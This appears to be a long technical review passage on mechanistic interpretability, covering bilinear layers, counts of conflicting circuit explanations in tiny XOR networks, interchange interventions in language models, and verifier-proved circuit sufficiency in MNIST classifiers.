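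Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare entire networks through their weights. Their measure, tensor similarity, extends cosine similarity to the full tables of two bilinear networks. In one test, they trained a one-layer house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trick worked on 96% of such images, and accuracy on normal test images was 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after they introduced the trick. In the table, a higher number means a sharper split between the before and after versions.

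| Basis of comparison | Split |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The change barely affected outputs on normal images. It was clearest in outputs on images with the diamond, but an investigator would have to know about the diamond first. Tensor similarity needs no images, and it indicated the right digit. However, it requires an earlier version of the network for comparison, and it didn't identify the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular parts.

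### The cost of choosing the architecture

All of this requires bilinear layers, which make almost no difference to accuracy on MNIST. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) measured 97.8% accuracy for a bilinear network and 97.7% for one with gated ReLU layers. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network scored 84.6%, compared with 86.8% for the best alternative. On the house numbers, Dooms and colleagues' networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

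Abohwo and Mosen tried to close the gap by putting a specially designed nonlinear function back into one of the two sums. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose to 86.2%, and the most important eigenvectors stayed very similar to those of a bilinear network. But with that function, the eigenvectors of the weights no longer add up exactly to the score.

Large models seem to lose little performance when they use bilinear layers. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found hardly any difference between bilinear and standard gated layers. Also making the attention layers bilinear raised the amount of training data needed by about 4%, though smaller models did much worse.

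Deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinear function, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes having to train a bilinear version from scratch as a practical obstacle. That may be too pessimistic, because Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from a 1.1-billion-parameter model during a short period of further training. Its final loss was only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept the function.

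### Patterns with more than one meaning

Eigenvectors can be polysemantic too. Because of the square, one pattern can represent one thing with its positive part and another with its negative part. In the 2024 paper, the second positive pattern for the digit 1 combined 1s with different slopes in this way. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in language models, where each feature appears in only a few inputs.

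Eigenvectors must also be at right angles to each other, so they can't all match features in superposition. Suppose a class score is (A · x)² + (B · x)², where A and B are the directions from the three-feature example, 120 degrees apart. Its eigenvectors lie along A + B and A − B, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5. Together these reproduce the score exactly, but neither eigenvector is one of the features. Finding A and B would require a further assumption, such as that the features rarely occur together.

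In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that training keeps the components of a bilinear layer separate, so that researchers can remove one without disturbing the others. Their proof assumes that the components already line up with those of the function the network is learning, and their experiments use small mathematical tasks, such as addition with remainders. Even if the result holds more widely, it would not show that each component has a single meaning, because the components are at right angles by definition.

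In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) relaxed the right-angle requirement. They trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the activations of existing language models, which need not be bilinear. Some features responded to recognizable groups of words, such as years. Autoencoders built on different assumptions about the shape of the features found the same overall set of directions in the activations but divided it into different features.

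## Counting every explanation of a small XOR network

More than one explanation may pass the same test, and if those explanations conflict, researchers can't use the test to tell which is right. Casper could check the proposed rule against his own, but researchers usually have no known answer to compare with. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations that pass the same tests, using networks so small that a computer could try vast numbers of candidates.

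They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standards.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep. They searched the network both from a circuit to an algorithm and from an algorithm to the units that might carry it out.

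### From a circuit to logic gates

To test a circuit, Méloux and colleagues removed every unit and connection outside it and ran the remainder as a network in its own right. The circuit error is the proportion of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different answers:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same answer) / (all inputs)

The hand-built XOR network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. The circuit that leaves out h₂ has an error of 0.25.

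The next step was to interpret each unit in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, which takes 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. An activation can be any number, so a threshold is needed to decide which activations count as 1. In the hand-built network, h₁ is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many inputs are 1. A threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR gate, and one of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The other unit, h₂, can only be an AND gate.

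The interpretation also has to be consistent from layer to layer, so two inputs that give the hidden units the same 0s and 1s must also give the same output. This rules out reading h₁ as AND, because both hidden units would then be 0 for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different outputs. With h₁ as OR, the output fits the gate "h₁ AND NOT h₂". It fits "h₁ XOR h₂" equally well, because those gates differ only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, which never happens. The network therefore has two consistent interpretations.

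### From an algorithm to units

The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for units that behave like its variables. For XOR, one candidate algorithm computes P = x₁ OR x₂ and Q = x₁ AND x₂, then outputs P AND NOT Q. The hypothesis for the hand-built network is that h₁ represents P and h₂ represents Q.

An interchange intervention tests such a hypothesis using two inputs, the base and the source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it has for the source. The researcher then makes the matching change in the network and compares the outputs. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged, but in an interchange intervention the algorithm predicts whether the output should change.

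Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the variable is Q.

| | P or h₁ | Q or h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, base | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Algorithm, with Q from the source | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network, base | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network, with h₂ from the source | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0, the network's −1 matches the algorithm's 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Méloux and colleagues call intervention interchange accuracy, is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the outputs match. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and the outputs match on all 16 for both variables, so each variable has an IIA of 1.

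Replacing the last step of the algorithm with P XOR Q lowers the IIA to 15/16, or 0.94, for each variable. When the base is (0, 0) and Q comes from (1, 1), P is 0 and Q is 1, so this version predicts an output of 1. The network outputs 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. Interchanges can therefore distinguish between algorithms that gate readings cannot, because they create combinations of activations that no input produces.

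But IIA is also lenient because it compares outputs only after thresholding. In causal scrubbing, a swap raised an output from 1 to 2, so the claim that h₁ only detects whether at least one input is 1 failed. With a threshold of 0.5, both outputs count as 1, and the claim passes.

### The counts

The trained XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent gate interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each. A mapping assigns each of an algorithm's variables to one or more units and specifies which activations count as 0 and 1. It is perfect if every variable has an IIA of 1. They counted only minimal mappings to avoid counting nested versions separately.

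The researchers then trained many more networks on various logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. This comparison leaves out networks for which a search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that excluded more than 30% of the network's components.

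Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute several gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they increased the number of gates to four, but did not change significantly with a fifth and sixth. They had expected the number to fall because a network with several tasks should have fewer spare units for each.

Changes to training helped less. Training until the error was very low modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Some untrained networks with random weights happened to compute a logic gate, and they also had several explanations.

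For a more realistic example, the researchers trained a network to distinguish MNIST 0s from 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three hidden layers of three units and a single output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, using the activations that the training images produced at that layer. This part has 21 connections, and 3,209 of its circuits were valid. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers can feed into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

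The digit experiment shows that having many inputs doesn't by itself make a circuit unique. But Méloux and colleagues could count the circuits only because the last layers were narrow, and they didn't count the gate interpretations of those circuits.

### Which explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units. This definition is broad, and their own examples include pairs that barely conflict.

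Another XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. For one circuit, with two units in each hidden layer, the paper lists all 24 interpretations. Each unit in the circuit's first hidden layer has three levels of activation, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. The unit acts as a NOR gate (the opposite of OR) or a NAND gate (the opposite of AND), depending on which two levels the threshold falls between. Half of the interpretations label the two units NAND and NOR, and the other half reverse the labels.

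The network has no such threshold, because each unit passes its level of activation to the next layer. The single description "both units track the number of 1s" would cover all 24 interpretations of this layer. Part of the surplus therefore comes from describing graded quantities as logic gates.

Other interpretations differ only for combinations of unit values that never occur. For example, two of the 24 interpretations are identical except for the output gate, which is NOT U in one and V AND NOT U in the other, where U and V are the units in the second hidden layer. These gates give different outputs only when U and V are both 0, which never happens in this network.

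| Input | U | V | NOT U | V AND NOT U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the gates only on the four actual inputs reduces the 24 interpretations to six, which differ in where they put the thresholds. But the two interpretations in the table conflict, because the output depends on V in only one of them. An interchange that runs (0, 1) with V's activation from (1, 1) could decide between them, because one predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0. The circuit search accepts both because it includes no interchanges.

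The algorithm search has near-duplicates too. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network. Two of them are

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

which are the same formula rewritten. They map to the same units, with some 0s and 1s relabelled. The other two formulas are also rewritings of each other, and they add a redundant second check of A OR B.

The mappings differ more substantially in where they locate a variable. For the first formula, either of two units in the first hidden layer can serve as A OR B. Changing either unit has the predicted effect, so these mappings conflict only if one assumes that a variable has a single location.

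All 85 circuits can each be sufficient to compute XOR, so proving that one is sufficient would not show that it is the only one. The circuits conflict only if someone also claims that the network relies on one of them and not on the others. Some of the 85 may also be near copies, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit.

Sometimes it is unclear whether two algorithms are different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses two algorithms that decide whether two pairs of symbols are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. The other also checks the first pair, but it calculates the final answer from all four symbols. The values in either algorithm determine the values in the other, so each is a translation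 of the other. Yet changing the result for the first pair in one algorithm corresponds to rewriting how the other calculates its answer. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on which translations one allows.

### Groups of units in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, published in November 2026, tests every subset of units in groups of 12, or 4,096 subsets per group. Such exhaustive testing is possible for small groups, but nobody can test every circuit in a language model.

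In one experiment, a small Qwen model chose between two possible capitals for a country. Zeroing 12 selected units reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions (resampling) left the lead almost unchanged. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.1, so zeroing them removed a constant that later layers depended on. The experiment provided no evidence that the units carried information about any particular capital.

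Another experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, the experiment replaced the activations of 12 selected units with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random units never had this effect.

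The smallest subset of the 12 units that changed the preference had between one and eight units, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change it. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer had a small lead, but in only four of the 13 where it had a large one. The researchers set the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

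In this second experiment, for units selected by the effect of zeroing them, resampling their activations from unrelated questions did about as much damage as zeroing them. The two tests had disagreed for capitals, so whether they disagree depends on the units, and a researcher has to run both to find out. The search for alternatives covered only the 12 selected units, so there may be others elsewhere in the models.

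Different sets of connections can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers suggest that the search method finds different circuits from a family of interchangeable ones.

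Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by varying the analysis instead of the inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small using 7,561 combinations of published settings, including different kinds of ablation and measures of success. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their functional agreement was hardly better than chance. Mahale then summarised each circuit in a simple statement about the model. The most common statement was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common was that it came mainly from late layers.

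These results are compatible, since one search method may find equivalent circuits while different methods find circuits that really differ. Mahale's study covers a single model and task. It finds that circuits of the same size agree with each other more than random ones do, so the search results were not purely random.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations need only be useful for prediction and control. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

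For the XOR network, though, a table of the four answers is enough to predict the output perfectly, without any tracing. Knowing the mechanism helps only with further predictions, such as the effect of changing a unit, and the surplus explanations can disagree about those. For example, NOT U implies that changing V will have no effect, while V AND NOT U implies that it can. Some uses also require analysts to agree. Mahale is concerned about the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which would be of little use if two competent analysts could file contradictory accounts.

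Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by sparsity, did not narrow the choice to one in their networks. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give an example from GPT-2, using the same kind of name-completion task as Mahale. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96. When the researchers zeroed all connections outside a circuit, it chose the right name every time.

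Although each circuit works alone, it is less clear that the model normally uses both. When Chen and colleagues removed either one from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the remaining circuit.

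Stricter causal criteria might exclude more candidates. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA only partly implements causal abstraction, the theory behind it, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. They suggest also requiring researchers to show that any component they leave out has no effect. This would count against a circuit that works only because the test disables the rest of the network.

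Causal tests also need limits on how they translate between activations and variables, because a complex enough translation can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted translations can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained an IIA of 100% on a name-completion task for language models with random weights.

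Most researchers allow only linear translations, which treat a variable as a direction in a layer, but these can mislead as well. A layer may have one direction that separates inputs by some feature and another that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that a linear translation can tie these directions together, so that an interchange makes the network appear to compute one from the other. They found such a translation for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Interchanges changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicted. But when they deleted those directions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after deleting random directions. The model probably wasn't using those directions to add, though it may have compensated for their loss. An explanation that passes both interchange and deletion tests is therefore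 more credible than one that passes only one of them.

Another approach is to accept many explanations and look for what they have in common. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same across inputs, training runs and levels of description. Consistency between inputs can depend considerably on the level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits of single units in language models are specific to a task but vary between examples of it. Circuits of whole attention heads and fully connected blocks are consistent between examples but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks.

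*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares two networks without first choosing an explanation for either. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To approximate this, Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether variants of different networks have activations as similar as variants of the same network. They tested the method on 600 small transformers that detected whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale where 1 means that the networks are indistinguishable, pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method can therefore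 group networks that work in similar ways, but a researcher still has to find out how they work.

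## Proving that a circuit in a digit classifier is sufficient

Méloux and colleagues could call a circuit perfect because they tested it on all four possible inputs to an XOR network. A digit classifier has far too many possible inputs for that. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample, so its output may still differ from the network's on other images, including some that look identical to the ones they tested.

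Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a neural network verifier to find circuits in an MNIST classifier whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's across small ranges of images. A verifier is a program that can prove a claim about a network's output for every input in a range.

### A circuit that matches only at the tested point

The hand-built XOR network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose a circuit keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero. For the input (1, 0), h₂ is already 0, so the circuit and the network both output 1. For (1.1, 0.1), the circuit outputs 1.2 and the network outputs 1.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. A test at (1, 0) alone would miss this difference of 0.4, which appears when each input increases by only 0.1.

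Searching for failures near each tested input helps, but a search can miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8. A gradient-based search, with 200 steps from each of ten starting points, found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that altered the network's answer. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a 2.

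### How a verifier bounds activations

The simplest way to cover a whole range of inputs is to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If each input to a unit has a midpoint m and can vary by r in either direction, then

midpoint of the total = w · m + b

variation of the total = |w| · r

where |w| is the list of weights without their signs. Suppose x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1. For h₂, both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so the total has a midpoint of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and varies by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. It therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the ReLU raises the lower end to 0, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The same calculation puts h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2.

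Applying the method to the output gives a range from 0.4 (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) to 1.2. This is correct but too wide, since the true range is 0.8 to 1. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which can't occur together because both units depend on the same sum. As *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains, interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, and the excess width grows from layer to layer.

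Verifiers narrow the bounds by carrying formulas forward instead of plain ranges, and by splitting the problem into cases. The total of h₁ is positive throughout this range, so its ReLU changes nothing and h₁ is x₁ + x₂. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes this shortcut, which works for any unit that stays on, or stays off, throughout the range. A unit like h₂, which could be either, requires separate cases. If h₂ is off, y = x₁ + x₂, and if h₂ is on, y = 2 − x₁ − x₂. In both cases y ranges from 0.8 to 1, so this is its exact range.

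Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear formulas with this kind of case-splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won the competition. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the verifier may run out of time without an answer. Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of case-splitting per check in their main MNIST experiments.

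Each circuit was joined with its network into one larger network so that the verifier could bound the difference between their outputs. For the XOR circuit, h₁ appears in both outputs and cancels, leaving a difference of 2h₂, which is at most 0.4. Bounding the outputs separately by interval arithmetic would only have shown that the difference is at most 0.8.

### What the proofs cover

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees and also combine them. Each requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. The range of images considered consists of all images in which every pixel is within ε of its value in a chosen image.

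| Guarantee | Inputs to the circuit | Values given to the removed units |
|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | Every image in the range | One fixed set of values (zeros in the experiments) |
| Patching robustness | The chosen images only | The activations from any image in the range |
| Both together | Every image in one range | The activations from any image in a second range |

For MNIST, the output in question is the logit for the correct digit. This is a weakness because the predicted digit can change even when that logit stays within the tolerance. If the correct digit's logit falls from 6 to 4.5, it is still within a tolerance of 2, but the classifier would now predict another digit whose logit is 5.

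Patching robustness has a different weakness. The replacement values come from images very similar to the chosen one, so a removed unit keeps nearly its normal activation. The proof shows that small variations in the removed units don't matter, but the circuit may still depend on those units' usual activations. If the replacement values came only from the chosen image, a circuit with no units would pass. Something close to this happened in one run of the combined test, where the search removed every unit. Hadad and colleagues excluded that run from their results.

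### Circuits for groups of three digits

The MNIST network had hidden layers of 13 and 11 ReLU units and ten output units, and was 95.2% accurate. Hadad and colleagues searched all 34 units for one circuit for each of 100 groups of three correctly classified test images. The three images in each group showed the same digit.

The search starts with the full network and works backwards from the output layer. It removes one unit at a time and checks whether the remaining circuit still meets the guarantee. If it doesn't, the search restores the unit. One pass takes 34 checks. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a simpler check that measured the difference only on the three images. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits met the guarantee over the whole range.

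The table gives average results for input robustness with a tolerance of 2. "Sampled" circuits come from the simpler check.

| ε | Units in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Units in proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12.6 | 46% | 14.5 | 11 minutes |
| 0.01 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| 0.05 | 12.6 | 0% | 28.8 | 28 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second. All the proved circuits held, which was guaranteed because the search used the same test as the evaluation. At ε = 0.01, a proved circuit had on average about four units that the sampled circuit lacked, and it omitted fewer than one of the sampled circuit's units. The sampled circuits therefore contained mostly the right units, but too few to hold throughout the range.

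Three images are a very small sample, and a sampled search that also tried altered copies of them would probably have done better. The failure rate also depends on the criterion. When the circuit had to preserve at least half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, which is closer to what matters for classification, 73% of the sampled circuits held at ε = 0.01. They averaged five units, compared with 12 for the proved circuits. When every logit had to stay within 4 of its original value, only 6% held.

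The circuits at ε = 0.05 average 28.8 units, but a circuit never needs more than 25: the 24 hidden units and the only one of the ten output units that affects the correct digit's logit. The extra units probably remain because some checks timed out, since the search keeps any unit it can't prove is safe to remove. The search took about 50 seconds per unit, which also suggests that many checks reached the time limit.

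For patching robustness, with ε = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.5, the proved circuits averaged 17 units, compared with 20 for circuits found by zeroing the removed units and 19 for circuits found by setting them to their average activations. Only 58% of the zeroing circuits and 56% of the average-activation circuits passed the patching test. These figures exclude the 12% of cases in which the test timed out. The proved circuits could be smaller because the removed units kept nearly normal activations, which is less disruptive than zeroing them.

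### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

Equal components cancel, so the full network outputs x₂. A circuit is acceptable here if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

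| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No acceptable circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | v₁ |

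(The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit leaves out v₆, but that circuit is also locally minimal.)

A quasi-minimal circuit takes the fewest checks to find. The search puts the units in a list and looks for a point where the circuit still passes with every unit up to there removed, but fails if the next one is removed too. Such a point must exist because the full network passes and the empty circuit fails, and repeatedly halving the list finds it in about six checks for 34 units. Finding a locally minimal circuit means repeating the one-at-a-time search until a whole pass removes nothing, which could take up to 595 checks.

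Even then, the search can stop at a circuit that contains a smaller acceptable one. In the hand-built XOR network, removing either hidden unit makes the answer for (1, 1) wrong but removing both doesn't, so a one-at-a-time search for that input keeps both. This problem can't arise if adding units to an acceptable circuit always leaves it acceptable, a property called monotonicity. If the search couldn't remove a unit from a larger circuit, it then couldn't remove that unit from a smaller circuit within it, so a single pass would give a subset-minimal circuit.

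Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined guarantee is monotonic under two conditions. The first, which is easy to arrange, is that the range for replacement values includes the range for inputs. The second is much harder to meet. If one image in the range produces certain activations in one group of units, and another image produces certain activations in a second group, then a single image must be able to produce both sets of activations. In the XOR example around (1, 0), some inputs give h₁ = 0.8 and others give h₂ = 0.2, but no input gives both. Most trained networks probably fail this condition too, so the proof of subset-minimality may not apply to them.

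If monotonicity holds, one can find a smallest circuit by first finding blocking sets, which are groups of units whose removal breaks the full network. Every acceptable circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set. Suppose the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}. The smallest set that includes a unit from each is {A, C}, so no acceptable circuit can have fewer than two units. If the verifier confirms that {A, C} is acceptable, it is a smallest circuit.

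For 50 single MNIST images, Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three units. The 34 units form 6,579 such sets, so each image needed thousands of checks, which they ran 14 at a time. For some images, the simple one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit as small as the lower bound.

### What a proof leaves out

Such a search produces a list of units but does not show what they do. Hadad and colleagues tentatively interpreted one circuit, from a convolutional network that classifies small photographs. For a picture of a bird, the proved circuit kept a filter in the first layer that the sampled circuit lacked. The filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where an adversarial change to the image was concentrated. They suggest that the filter may help keep the output stable, but this is a single example, and they did not test this suggestion by removing the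 filter.

Proving that a circuit is sufficient also doesn't show that it is the only sufficient circuit. In the six-component network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both output the right answer for every input. Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that trained networks have many such alternatives.

The ranges are also narrow. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an MNIST image's grey scale. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixels by far more than that. Each circuit is proven sufficient only for images almost identical to its own three images, and another group of 3s may need a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the search will return the same circuit if a limited number of examples in the dataset change, but this doesn't guarantee how the circuit will behave on new images.

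Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline results can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

All of these guarantees concern the network's output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that an explanation should also match what happens in between. They treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. One set of functions translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into activations. The program must then satisfy four axioms:

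| | Compared with the network's internal values | Compared with the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Given the network's previous values, the program's step predicts its next ones | Replacing one of the network's steps with the program's leaves the answer unchanged |
| All steps so far | Run from the input, the program predicts the network's values at each step | Replacing all the network's steps up to some point leaves the answer unchanged |

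The second row is necessary because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong for 2% of inputs could together be wrong for up to 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate how often each axiom fails on a sample of inputs and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. This covers typical inputs from the whole dataset but doesn't prove that the axioms hold for every input, so the explanation could still fail for an unusual one. Hadad and colleagues' proofs rule out any exception, but only within a tiny range and only for the output.

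The main example is a small transformer that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, and the transformer decides whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. According to the explanation, the first block reads the conditions, 34 hidden units in the second block test different assignments, and the output is "yes" if any of these units is on.

Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the hidden units. The simple one lists assignments that turn each unit on, while the detailed one uses a decision tree for each unit. The table gives upper limits on the failure rates of both descriptions.

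| | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which hidden units are on | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changes the transformer's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description is better when judged by the answer alone, but considerably worse at describing the hidden units. Causal scrubbing can miss such differences because it compares only outputs.

Whether an explanation satisfies the axioms depends on how precisely the internal values have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a network that does modular addition. It passed almost perfectly when they treated values with the same later effects as equal, but when they rounded the values to one decimal place, the explanation of one step failed on every input. As with interchange interventions, the translations need limits.

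### The difficulty of larger networks

The MNIST search took ten minutes for 34 units, or about 18 seconds per check. At that rate, a single pass over the roughly 459,000 units in Llama 3.1 8B would take more than three months, and each check would take far longer, if it finished at all. For larger image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues removed whole convolutional filters instead of single units. Finding each circuit in a network with 72 filters still took about 50 minutes.

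Faster computers alone are unlikely to solve this. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with the size of a fully connected network. Even for one input, finding a circuit below a given size that preserves the network's answer is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the circuit must work for all inputs, the problem falls in a class thought to be harder still, because even checking one candidate is then difficult. The problem remains hard when the network's depth is limited, and many approximate versions are also hard. These results extend to transformers, since they contain fully connected layers.

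Quasi-minimal circuits are an exception. For one input, each check only requires running the circuit, so the halving search is fast even in a large network. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many units it doesn't need. Also, for a continuous range of inputs, each check becomes a verification problem, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

These results describe the worst case, and proving sufficiency may be much easier for a particular trained network. Gowal and colleagues made verification easier by training image classifiers to keep their interval bounds narrow, and could then verify networks much larger than the MNIST classifier here. Sufficiency might be easier to prove for circuits in such networks too, but those circuits would explain a network trained for verification rather than the ordinary one.
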